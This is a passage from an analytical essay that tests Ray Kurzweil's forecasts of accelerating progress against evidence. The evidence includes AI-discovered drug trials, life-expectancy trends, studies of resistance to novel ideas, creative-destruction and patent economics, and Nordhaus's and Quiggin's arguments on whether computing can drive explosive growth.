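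AI could improve the weaker parts of drug research, though Scannell expected only modest gains in the near term because biological data are so poor. His essay predates most of the clinical results. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed phase I, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the industry's usual rate. In phase II, which first tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate. With only ten drugs, the true phase II rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent.

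Results since then have also been mixed. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The highest-dose group had only 18 patients, so a larger trial is needed to confirm the result. Also in 2025, Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped its lead drug for a brain disorder after longer follow-up failed to confirm an early benefit. In December 2025 Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug designed with the help of computational physics and machine learning, had succeeded in two large final-stage trials.

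AI has shortened the design stage of drug development. Insilico took about eighteen months to get from a target to a candidate drug, a step that usually takes several years. Clinical trials still depend on recruiting patients and waiting to see what happens to them.

### A year of life for each year that passes

In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), an extract from his latest book, Kurzweil predicts that by the end of the 2020s biological simulators will produce some key safety and efficacy data in hours rather than years. He accepts that people will have legitimate safety concerns and expects "bureaucratic resistance", but thinks the technology will eventually prevail because it is effective.

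Kurzweil predicts that faster medical progress will lead to "longevity escape velocity", the point at which a year of scientific progress adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy. In about 2006 he expected to pass that point within fifteen years, by about 2021, but he has since given later dates. In the 2024 book he predicts around 2030 for "the most diligent and informed people", and on StarTalk he said 2029. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reports that he told an audience in October 2025 it would be roughly 2032, and Ynetnews gave the same date in July 2026.

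According to Business Today (2026), Kurzweil estimates that progress already adds about five months of life expectancy for each year lived. Measured life expectancy has risen much more slowly. American life expectancy at birth rose from about 77.8 years in 2006 to 79.0 in 2024, less than a month per year. Drug overdoses held that figure down, so Japan is a better comparison. Over the same period, life expectancy there rose from 85.8 to 87.1 years for women, or about 0.9 months per year, and from 79.0 to 81.1 years for men, or about 1.4 months per year.

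Kurzweil could reply that averages reveal little about the most diligent people. Income is a rough proxy for good care and information. The economist Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2016 that life expectancy among the richest 5 percent of Americans rose by 2.3 years for men and 2.9 years for women between 2001 and 2014. That is a little over two months per year for men and nearly three for women, a much larger gain than among the poor but still far less than twelve months per year.

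The longer record doesn't look exponential either. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel, whose 2002 article Kurzweil cites, found that life expectancy for women in the leading country had risen by almost three months a year for 160 years, which is linear growth. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported in 2024 that gains in the longest-lived countries had slowed since 1990. Rich countries have few infant deaths left to prevent, and saving someone aged 85 adds about six years of life, compared with about 80 for a newborn.

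For Kurzweil's 2032 forecast to be right, the yearly gain would have to more than double in six years from his own estimate of five months, or grow roughly tenfold from Japan's recent pace. Past trends don't rule out such a jump, but they give no reason to expect one, so the forecast depends on simulated trials replacing human ones very soon. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to replace some animal tests with computer models and laboratory-grown human tissue, but it still required trials in people. Those trials usually take six years or more, so most of the drugs that patients could be taking in 2032 would already have to be in trials.

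## How institutions treat new ideas and reward successful ones

In medicine it was hard to tell needless caution from caution that saved lives, because nobody can see how a blocked drug would have turned out. Researchers have tried to get around this by showing the same ideas to different judges and by following new ideas for years after publication. These studies test the first half of the cultural objection, that people resist radical innovation. Economists have studied the second half, which concerns reward, mainly through profits and patents.

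### New ideas in front of judges

Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010), in *The Bias Against Creativity*, asked why people who praise creativity so often reject creative ideas. They suspected that people have an unadmitted dislike of creative ideas, which shows when they feel uncertain. In their first experiment, they made 28 of the 73 participants feel uncertain by telling them they might win extra money in a random lottery. All 73 then took a timed sorting test, which measured how quickly they paired words such as "novel" or "useful" with pleasant words like "sunshine" and unpleasant ones like "poison".

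The uncertain group associated the unpleasant words more with creativity than with practicality, while the other 45 people showed the opposite pattern. The groups differed by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. When asked directly, both groups rated creativity and practicality about equally highly.

In the second experiment, 140 students wrote an essay arguing either that every problem has only one correct solution or that it has more than one. They then rated a running shoe whose fabric changes thickness to cool the foot. The "one solution" group gave it 5.06 out of 7 for creativity, and the other group gave it 5.76.

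This is weaker evidence of resistance than it first appears. The students rated the shoe's creativity, not whether anyone should make it, and 5.06 is still a favourable score. When Mueller and colleagues controlled for scores on the sorting test, the gap between groups shrank only from 0.64 to 0.56 points, so the hidden bias accounted for about an eighth of it. The sorting test is also a doubtful guide to behaviour. Patrick Forscher and colleagues pooled 492 studies in 2019 and found little evidence that changing people's scores on such tests changes what they do.

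Grant reviewers make decisions with more at stake. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues helped an American medical school run a competition for research ideas on hormone-related disease. They randomly assigned each of 142 reviewers 15 of the 150 proposals, with the applicants' names hidden, and collected 2,130 scores. The twelve best proposals each won $2,500 and a better chance at a share of $1 million in later grants.

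A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords. The researchers measured novelty by the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. With other differences held constant, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel on a ten-point scale. That is slightly more than the standard deviation of all the scores. The estimate uses the 689 scores with full information about the proposal and its author.

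Almost all of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the rest, a little more novelty raised the score. This preference for incremental over radical novelty is what the objection from culture would predict. But nobody can assign novelty at random, and Boudreau and colleagues accept that very novel proposals might really be worth less on average.

Reviewers were assigned at random, and those who worked closest to a proposal's subject scored it about a point lower than those who worked furthest away, probably because experts notice more flaws. Some apparent resistance to new ideas may therefore just reflect reviewers' knowledge of what can go wrong.

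Journals seem to treat novelty better than grant reviewers do. In *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (2022), Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues studied 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 to physics journals. They measured novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in each reference list were. Manuscripts in the most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those in the least novel fifth. Conventional grounding made a larger difference, 16.3 points, so the editors favoured new combinations that rested on familiar work.

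The two results can both be right, because journal editors see finished results while grant reviewers see only a plan. If both are right, resistance is strongest before anyone has evidence that an idea works, which is also when researchers most need funding for it.

### Slow recognition and the death of stars

Novel papers also take longer to find readers. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) followed 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 for fourteen years. They counted an article as novel if its references included two journals that no earlier article had cited together, and scored it higher if those journals had little in common. Only 11 percent of the articles cited a new pair. They called articles that scored in the top 1 percent of their field "highly novel."

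Highly novel articles had 40 percent higher odds of ending up among the most-cited 1 percent, or about 14 in a thousand instead of 10. In the first three years they were less likely than other papers to be among the most cited, and they moved ahead only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to move ahead. The extra citations came mostly from other fields. Highly novel work also appeared in journals with impact factors, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal, 18 percent lower than expected.

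Universities and funders often judge researchers on two or three years of citations. If they do this every year, they will keep choosing against novel work, which would lower the growth rate itself. Wang and colleagues infer this risk from citation records and did not observe funders rejecting anyone. Their measure also gives higher scores to work that crosses between fields, so it could miss a radical idea within a single field.

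The physicist Max Planck thought a new scientific truth wins when its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared 3,076 of these scientists' narrow subfields with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

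After a star scientist's death, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison fields, while the number by other researchers rose by 8.6 percent. The number of papers by these other researchers that reached the top 1 percent for citations rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise. Most of the growth came from papers that did not cite the subfield's existing literature.

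Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars used their power over grants and journals to keep rivals out. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a leading figure. After a star died, fewer outsiders entered the field if the star's collaborators still controlled funding or journals, so some active gatekeeping did happen then.

The total number of papers rose by only about 5 percent, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from no change. A star's presence therefore affected the direction of a field much more than its volume. Earlier research also offers little support for Planck's claim about the revolutions he probably had in mind. In 1978 David Hull and two colleagues found that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in how soon British scientists accepted Darwin's theory. Contrary to the objection from culture, Azoulay and colleagues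 suggest that established scientists can delay ordinary advances more than true revolutions, which become too important to ignore.

### Croppers, dairy farmers and salmon

Outside science, resistance usually comes from people who stand to lose their income. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *The Lever of Riches* (1990) that every successful technique creates vested interests, meaning people whose skills and equipment lose value if something better arrives. These people try to stop the replacement through laws, guild rules or force. Mokyr uses this to help explain why no past society stayed technologically creative for very long.

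The Yorkshire croppers used both law and force against two machines that threatened their skilled, well-paid work. They finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and cutting it level with heavy hand shears. The gig mill raised the surface mechanically, and the shearing frame worked several pairs of shears at once. A law of the 1550s prohibited gig mills, and croppers paid lawyers to have it enforced, but Parliament suspended the old woollen laws in 1803 and repealed them in 1809.

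In early 1812 croppers calling themselves Luddites began smashing the frames at night. In April they attacked Rawfolds Mill, where the owner and a few soldiers shot two of them dead. Later that month some Luddites murdered the manufacturer William Horsfall. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The government sent some 12,000 troops to the areas of unrest in England, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men.

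None of this slowed the spread of the machines much. The historian E. P. Thompson cites contemporary figures for Yorkshire showing that gig mills increased from 5 to 72 between 1806 and 1817, and machine-driven shears from 100 to 1,462. The number of these shears therefore doubled about every 2.8 years over a period that included the riots. The machines took the croppers' work, as they had feared, and by 1817 only 763 of 3,378 croppers had full-time work.

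Machine-breaking sometimes worked. In 1830 farm labourers across southern England destroyed threshing machines, which had taken away much of their winter work. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the old scale for years. In a 2020 study comparing parishes, Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found more unrest where threshing machines had spread, but less where workers could easily find other jobs. The labourers were reacting to lost income, and they lost less where other work was available.

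Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of technology policy, reached a similar view in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), which covers disputes over innovations from coffee to genetically modified salmon. He argues that people fear losing their livelihood, identity or way of life more than they fear novelty. Margarine is one of his clearest cases. American dairy farmers won a federal tax on it in 1886 and a much higher one on yellow margarine in 1902. Congress repealed the taxes in 1950, but Wisconsin banned the sale of yellow margarine until 1967. By then Americans were eating more margarine than butter.

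The salmon, which reaches market size in little more than half the usual time, did worse. Its developer, AquaBounty, sought American approval in 1995 and got it in 2015. Many supermarkets then refused to stock the fish, and in late 2024 the company announced the end of its fish farming. Juma's cases show how resistance works, but he chose them because there was resistance, so we can't use them to estimate how often new technologies meet it.

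### Creative destruction

Joseph Schumpeter popularised the term "creative destruction" in 1942 for the way new products and firms ruin old ones as an economy grows. The 2025 Nobel prize in economics recognised work on this process. Mokyr received half for identifying what sustained technological growth requires, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for their 1992 mathematical model of creative destruction.

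In a simple version of the model, n researchers produce innovations at an average rate of λ × n a year, where λ measures how productive each researcher is. Each innovation multiplies productivity by γ, and its owner takes the whole market until somebody else replaces it. The average growth rate is

λ × n × ln γ.

If the owner earns a profit of π a year and the interest rate is r, an innovation is worth

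π / (r + λn).

The λn in the second formula is the chance each year that a rival will wipe out the profit. The innovation that earns one firm its profit also ends the previous winner's, so a society that wants this growth has to let firms fail.

The formulas also imply that lasting resistance would slow growth. Suppose an innovation arrives every ten years on average and raises productivity by 20 percent. Productivity then grows 1.8 percent a year and doubles in 38 years. If established firms block one innovation in four, growth falls to 1.4 percent a year and doubling takes 51 years.

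Blocking also reduces the incentive to invent. At an interest rate of 5 percent, an innovation is worth 6.7 years of profit without blocking. With blocking, an innovation that gets through is worth 8 years of profit, because its owner is safer from rivals. But only three in four get through, so the expected reward falls to 6 years of profit. Fewer people would go into research, and growth would fall further.

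With a fixed number of researchers, this model gives ordinary exponential growth, not double exponential growth. It also assumes that the same effort keeps producing the same percentage gain, which has not been true of computer chips.

Mokyr's half of the prize concerns where the ideas come from. He distinguishes knowledge of why things work from knowledge of how to make them. For most of history, craftsmen improved their methods without understanding them, and the improvements petered out. In eighteenth-century Britain the two kinds of knowledge began to strengthen each other, much as better tools lead to better designs in Kurzweil's law. Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that this happened because educated Europeans had come to believe that people could understand nature and use it to improve their lives. If he is right, the objection is incomplete, because culture can produce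 innovation as well as resist it. But in his explanation, growth still depends on beliefs, which can change.

### How much innovators keep

William Nordhaus, the economist who measured early computer speeds, estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) also examined major industries and again found that the share was tiny.

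Two estimates produce this figure. Innovators keep about 7 percent of the value at first, and competitors then erode their profits by about 20 percent a year, while the benefit to society continues. In a simple version of the calculation with a discount rate of 9 percent, the share kept is

7% × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.20) = 2.2%.

A different discount rate would change the estimate, but the share can't exceed the initial 7 percent. Returns also vary enormously around the average, since most innovators lose money and a few become very rich. At the average share, an innovation worth $1 trillion to society would still bring its owner $22 billion.

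Most of the wealth from an innovation goes to buyers, through lower prices and better products. This helps explain why societies accept many innovations they once fought. It also means that a valuable innovation can be too unprofitable for anyone to develop. Competition causes part of this problem, because the faster rivals copy an innovation, the less its inventor earns.

Established firms have a further reason not to develop new products. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist that introduces a better product mostly replaces its own sales. Suppose it earns $60 million a year from the old product and could earn $100 million from a new one. It would gain $40 million a year, while a newcomer that took over the market would gain the full $100 million. If developing the product costs the equivalent of $70 million a year, only the newcomer would profit from doing so.

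Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that the calculation changes if a newcomer is about to enter. Suppose the newcomer would earn $50 million and competition would cut the old firm's profit to $20 million. The old firm now gains $80 million by developing the product first, more than the newcomer would earn. A monopolist may therefore innovate to keep its market if it believes the newcomer will enter.

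Mitsuru Igami studied the hard-disk industry's move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, when newcomers adopted the smaller drives more readily than established makers. He estimated in 2017 that established makers' fear of taking sales from their own older drives explained at least 57 percent of that difference, even though they had lower costs and good reason to enter first. Disk drives kept improving because newcomers could enter the market. This supports Kurzweil's view that new methods replace old ones, but only where outsiders can raise money and find customers.

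More competition doesn't always lead to more innovation. In 2005 Aghion, Howitt and three colleagues found that British firms patented more as competition increased, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, firms that had fallen behind saw too little profit in catching up. When Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis for American firms in 2013, he found a mildly negative relationship at all levels of competition. Kurzweil's "economic imperative" is too simple if intense rivalry can also make research less worthwhile.

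### Patents and the long wait

Budish, Roin and Williams (2013), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, asked whether the profit motive leads companies to favour research that pays off quickly. A patent normally lasts twenty years from filing. Drug companies file early, so a long trial uses up years in which they could have sold the drug without competition.

Cancer drugs are useful for studying this effect because a company usually has to show that patients live longer. A private company funded a three-year trial for advanced prostate cancer, while the US government's National Cancer Institute funded an eighteen-year trial for prostate cancer that had not spread.

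The next table shows how much the longer wait matters, assuming that both drugs are worth $1 a year once they are on sale, that the patent starts with the trial, and that money loses 10 percent of its value each year.

| | Value with a 3-year trial | Value with an 18-year trial | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the company, until the patent expires | $6.05 | $0.30 | 20 to 1 |
| To society, which benefits indefinitely | $7.41 | $1.65 | 4.5 to 1 |

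Society also prefers the quicker drug, but much less strongly than the company does. American law can extend a drug patent by up to five years, which would raise the $0.30 to $0.83 but still leave a large gap.

Actual research fits this calculation. Of the cancer trials registered between 1973 and 2011, more than 17,000 enrolled patients whose cancer had returned, and fewer than 500 tried to prevent cancer. Trials for cancer that had spread were about twice as common as trials for cancer that had not.

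This could mean that early cancers offer fewer scientific opportunities. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at cancers where companies don't have to wait for survival results. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) explains that trials for leukaemias and lymphomas can often use blood counts instead. In these cancers, research did not decline as patients' expected survival increased. According to IFP, an American think tank, blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment than solid tumours, and each year cut from the wait raises investment by 7 to 23 percent.

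Budish and colleagues found that long waits for survival results discouraged both publicly and privately funded trials, but private ones significantly more. All six drugs approved to prevent cancer had either avoided the wait or relied on publicly funded trials. Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost 890,000 years of life because of the long waits. They can't tell how much of this loss comes from the patent system and how much from managers who care too much about the short term.

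*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, which covers trials in the least developed countries, reports a finding contrary to that of Budish and colleagues. Companies there mainly sponsored trials in breast, lung, prostate and bowel cancer, and patients with most of these cancers survive relatively long. But these are also among the most common cancers, so they offer the largest markets. Budish and colleagues' test is better because they compared stages of disease and roughly adjusted for market size.

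Rewarding wealth therefore pulls research towards quick results, at least in cancer. Quick results are often incremental. The drug Avastin, for example, extended the survival of people with advanced lung cancer from 10.3 months to 12.3. But a radical innovation can also pay off quickly if its makers can test and sell it within a year or two, as they often can with software. This distortion should therefore be much weaker in computing than in medicine, which is another reason for their growth rates to differ.

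Funders can also change the incentive. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute gives long grants and tolerates early failure. Its scientists produced many more highly cited papers, and also more papers that hardly anyone cited.

### Why the same society resists and rewards

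Institutions resisted the biochemist Katalin Karikó's work for years, then rewarded it once it succeeded. She spent the 1990s trying to turn messenger RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions to a cell's protein-making machinery, into medicines. She won almost no grants, and the University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995. Leading journals turned down the 2005 paper in which she and Drew Weissman showed how to stop the molecule from triggering inflammation. The main Covid-19 vaccines later used their method. Pfizer's vaccine brought in about $37 billion in 2021, the university earned large royalties, and Karikó and Weissman won a Nobel prize in 2023.

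The reviewers of the 1990s were judging an unproven idea, while the buyers of 2021 had trial results. That difference in timing explains much of the apparent contradiction, and the size of each person's stake explains more of it. If a machine would cost 1,000 weavers $10,000 each and save 10 million shoppers $5 each every year, the shoppers would gain five times as much in total as the weavers lost, but each weaver would have far more reason to fight the machine than any shopper would have to defend it. The weavers also know that the machine threatens their work, whereas the people who will one day work in the new industry don't yet know that they will benefit.

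Rivalry between states weakens resistance to new machines. By the early 1600s Dutch weavers had a loom that wove a dozen or more ribbons at once. Guild weavers across Europe demanded bans. The Holy Roman Emperor prohibited the loom in 1685, and Hamburg's senate had one burned in public. But a merchant named Emanuel Hoffmann had brought the loom to Basel in the 1660s, and the city allowed it over the ribbon weavers' protests. Basel became one of Europe's main ribbon producers, and its competitors eventually had to allow the loom too. After riots against cotton machinery in 1779, English magistrates at Preston resolved that destroying the machines would only send them abroad and damage British trade.

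Rivalry between states can greatly reduce the chance that a new machine is banned everywhere. If each of ten independent states has an 80 percent chance of banning a machine, the chance that all ten will ban it is about 11 percent, compared with 80 percent for a single empire with the same attitudes. Mokyr attributes much of Europe's inventiveness to its political division, because a thinker in trouble with one ruler could move to another country.

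This protection depends on states deciding separately, and it fails if they copy one another's rules or if one of them controls the only large market. It is also slow. Saxony openly permitted the ribbon loom only in 1765, about a century after Basel. Rivalry between states makes a useful invention likely to survive somewhere, but it doesn't determine how fast the invention spreads or improves.

### Evidence that could count against the objection

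The objection can be tested if it implies that lasting resistance lowers the growth rate and affects radical innovations most. One test would be to fund a random sample of the proposals that reviewers rejected as too novel. If these did no better than the reviewers expected, the low scores were justified. Some funders, including Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, have already used lotteries to choose among proposals, though usually only those that reviewers considered good enough.

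Genetically modified crops provide a test on a larger scale. American farmers grow modified varieties on more than 90 percent of their corn land, while European farmers grow hardly any because of public opposition and strict rules. If resistance lowers growth rates, American yields should have grown faster than European ones. But in 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no clear sign in national yield records for corn, cotton and soybeans that modified crops had made yields grow faster.

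Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim, however, pooled 147 studies in 2014 and found that adopting modified crops raised yields by 22 percent on average, with larger gains in developing countries, where farmers lose more of their harvest to pests. Hybrid corn, which improves by 1.2 percent a year, would take about seventeen years to gain that much. A one-time gain like this raises yields without making them grow faster afterward. European opposition may also have discouraged companies from developing better modified crops for anyone, a loss that would not show up in a comparison between Europe and America.

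## Economic growth since Kurzweil's forecast

An economy's output combines everything its people sell, from computer chips to haircuts, weighted by price, so its growth is the broadest test of Kurzweil's claim that progress as a whole is speeding up. His 2001 essay forecast that the economy's underlying growth rate would "continue to double approximately every decade". The forecast appeared under a heading that denied the growth of the 1990s was a bubble.

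Kurzweil complained that the U.S. Federal Reserve treated 3.5 percent a year as the fastest growth possible without inflation. He thought the economy could already grow faster. If the growth rate was 3.5 percent in 2000 and doubled every decade, it would be 7 percent in 2010, 14 percent in 2020 and about 21 percent in 2026.

### The forecast against the record

The table compares this rule with official American figures and with approximate world figures from the International Monetary Fund. It splits the record at 2019 because the pandemic recession and rebound distort the years just after.

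| Average growth per year | Kurzweil's rule | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 5.2% | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 10.0% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 2019–2025 | 16.7% | 2.4% | 3% |

Under the rule, the American economy would have been about ten times as large in 2025 as in 2000, but it was only 1.7 times as large. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank FAI, found that American growth exceeded 3.5 percent in only two years between 2002 and 2024: 2004, early in the housing boom, and 2021, during the pandemic recovery. The world economy grew faster than the American economy mainly because China, India and other poorer countries were adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

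The economist Arnold Kling, who took Kurzweil's forecast seriously, proposed a benchmark on Econlib (2005). If output per person in 2025 was more than five times its 2005 level, worries about the national debt and the cost of pensions would look trivial. That required growth of 8.4 percent a year. American output per person actually rose by about 30 percent over the whole twenty years. (FAI's figures of $44,000 and $70,000 suggest 60 percent, but they appear to use the prices of different years.)

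The rule fits the years before the forecast no better. If the growth rate had doubled every decade to reach 3.5 percent in 2000, it would have been only 0.1 percent in 1950. The American economy grew by between 3 and 4.5 percent a year in every decade from the 1950s to the 1990s. Kurzweil wrote that the rise in the growth rate had been too small to notice until the 1990s. His evidence was that output per worker had grown by 1.6 percent a year until 1994, then by 2.4 percent, and by 5.3 percent in mid-2000. But six years is too short a period to establish a trend. Output per hour grew by nearly 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2005, about 1.5 percent from then until 2019, and about 2 percent since.

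Kurzweil also calculated that share prices should triple, adding $40 trillion, if investors replaced linear expectations with exponential ones. He expected this shift to take several years. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by about 40 percent between January 2001 and October 2002, and did not reach three times its January 2001 level until 2021. His forecast that the surviving internet companies would recover was more accurate. Amazon had lost more than 90 percent of its value by late 2001 but later became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

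### Output that the statistics miss

In his 2024 book, which FAI quotes at length, Kurzweil acknowledges that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s. He thinks much of the missing growth happened but wasn't counted, because official figures leave out free services and improvements in quality.

Kurzweil argued in 2001 that official statistics overstated inflation, and so understated growth, by at least one percentage point a year because they missed improvements in quality. He drew on the economists Pete Klenow and Mark Bils, who estimated that existing goods were improving by 1.5 percent a year, while the statistics allowed for only 0.5 percent. Adding one percentage point to annual growth since 2000 would raise the American economy's gain from 1.7-fold to 2.2-fold, still far short of tenfold.

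If the statistics understate growth by the same amount every year, they will still show an acceleration, because the error lowers the early growth rates as much as the later ones. Philippe Aghion, Peter Klenow and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the statistics had missed about half a percentage point of growth a year between 1983 and 2013. The missing growth was larger after 2005 than before, but only by a tenth or two of a point.

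Free services are harder to value. Kurzweil points out that the computer he used as a student at MIT added its full price of $3.1 million to measured output, while a far more powerful smartphone adds only a few hundred dollars. He also values the time people spend on social media at the minimum wage, which gives $287 billion for American Facebook users in 2020. He puts the benefit of all social media at over $1 trillion a year.

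This method probably overstates the gain. Someone who chooses TikTok over mowing a neighbour's lawn for $20 may just dislike mowing. Much of the time people spend on social media also replaced television, which was often free too, so only the improvement over television counts as new. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead offered people money to give up Facebook. They calculated in 2019 that including Facebook's value would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth since 2004.

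American output in 2025 was about $31 trillion, but under Kurzweil's rule it would have been about $180 trillion. His $1 trillion estimate for social media is less than 1 percent of the difference. Chad Syverson tested the same defence against a much smaller gap in 2017. He calculated that the productivity slowdown after 2004 had cost the United States about $3 trillion a year by 2015. He found that even the largest estimates of the value of free internet services fell well short of that.

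### A sector that shrinks as it improves

Kurzweil was right that computing would keep improving rapidly, but wrong to expect the rest of the economy to follow. Nordhaus (2017) explains in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that it need not, because the economy "does not run on bits alone". People need physical goods such as food, and producing most things takes labour, energy and materials as well as information.

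Computing's share of spending depends on how readily people replace other things with computing as it gets cheaper. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If computing becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to everything else, the elasticity is the percentage by which purchases of computing rise relative to purchases of everything else. When the elasticity is above 1, people buy enough additional computing to raise its share of spending, and when it is below 1, the share falls.

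Suppose computing makes up 10 percent of spending, roughly the American government's estimate of the digital economy's share of output in 2022. Suppose also that its price halves every two years and nothing else improves. Computing then grows at 35 percent a year, continuously compounded, and contributes 10 percent of that, or 3.5 percentage points, to economic growth.

After ten years the price of computing has fallen 32-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, people buy 5.7 times (the square root of 32) as much computing relative to everything else, so relative spending on it falls to 5.7/32, or 18 percent, of its earlier level. The table shows computing's share of spending and the growth of the whole economy for three elasticities.

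| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% share, 3.5% growth | 10% share, 3.5% growth | 10% share, 3.5% growth |
| After 10 years | 1.9% share, 0.7% growth | 10% share, 3.5% growth | 39% share, 13% growth |
| After 20 years | 0.3% share, 0.1% growth | 10% share, 3.5% growth | 78% share, 27% growth |

Computing improves a thousandfold in all three cases, but when the elasticity is low, it becomes almost free and stops mattering to growth. A high elasticity makes growth rise even faster than Kurzweil forecast, though in this example growth can never exceed computing's own rate of 35 percent.

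### Nordhaus's tests

Growth can rise without limit only if information technology also replaces the workers who produce things. Nordhaus shows this with a model in which output depends on labour and on "information capital", meaning computers, software and the machines they control. If the elasticity of substitution between the two stays above 1, capital eventually does nearly all the work, and then

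growth rate of output = h + s × (Y/K).

Here h is the rate at which information capital improves, s is the share of output that people invest, and Y/K is output per unit of capital. Y/K grows at the rate h, so the growth rate grows exponentially. This is Kurzweil's double exponential. If h were 7 percent a year, the second term would double every decade. His forecast is therefore consistent with standard growth theory, provided machines can replace workers easily enough.

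Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, information capital that improves by 10 percent a year, and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25. Growth became explosive only after about 70 years. Wages also grew explosively, even as workers' share of income fell towards zero.

Nordhaus first looked for signs of acceleration in what Americans buy. Across 89 categories of consumer spending from 1929 to 2012, the categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This shift has lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information goods and services gained share, but he found no consistent evidence that demand for them was elastic.

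He then applied six tests to production, using American data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
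| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | It did, slowly | Positive |
| Unmeasured gains appear as faster productivity growth in other industries | No broad increase | Negative |

Only two of Nordhaus's six tests pointed to acceleration, and both did so weakly. Nordhaus defines a singularity as economic growth above 20 percent a year, a level that Kurzweil's rule projected for 2025. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital receives about 80 percent of income. If capital's share kept rising at its recent pace, that would happen around 2100.

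These dates deserve less confidence than the test results. Nordhaus extended the two positive trends at their recent pace, but in his own model they speed up as a singularity approaches. A contributor to the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of short-term data, but still took the tests as evidence against a singularity soon. In the journal version, Nordhaus (2021) calls his conclusion tentative and offers the tests as an early warning. The tests would probably look slightly more positive now, since workers' share of American business income fell to a record low in 2025 and AI companies have invested heavily in data centres. But productivity growth, the most direct test, has recovered only to about 2 percent.

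### Quiggin's knife-edge

The economist John Quiggin reached a similar conclusion in his 2005 review of *The Singularity Is Near*. He reissued the review in October 2026 after a new debate about AI and growth reminded him of it. In the new introduction to *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), he calls the part about demand for computing the most relevant today.

Quiggin distinguished two ways that computers a thousand times more powerful could affect the economy. They might do much the same jobs as before at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to growth would shrink towards zero. Or digital methods might take over more of the economy, so that each new area began to improve as quickly as computing. This had already happened in communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent around 1990, at least for the types that could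 be digitised, according to *Singularity review repost* (John Q, 2012).

Growth stays near its usual 3 percent only if the elasticity of demand for computing is very close to 1. Quiggin calls this a knife-edge, because a small change in the elasticity in either direction eventually leads to a quite different outcome.

It would be a strange coincidence for the elasticity to stay so close to 1 for decades, but he suggests a reason. In weather forecasting and many other problems, each equal improvement in the result takes several times as much computing as the one before. The benefit of q units of computing is then a × ln(q), where a is a constant. Buyers keep buying until the benefit of one more unit, a/q, equals its price p. So

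p × q = a,

and total spending is the same at any price, which means an elasticity of exactly 1. If much of computing works like this, steady growth is what we should expect.

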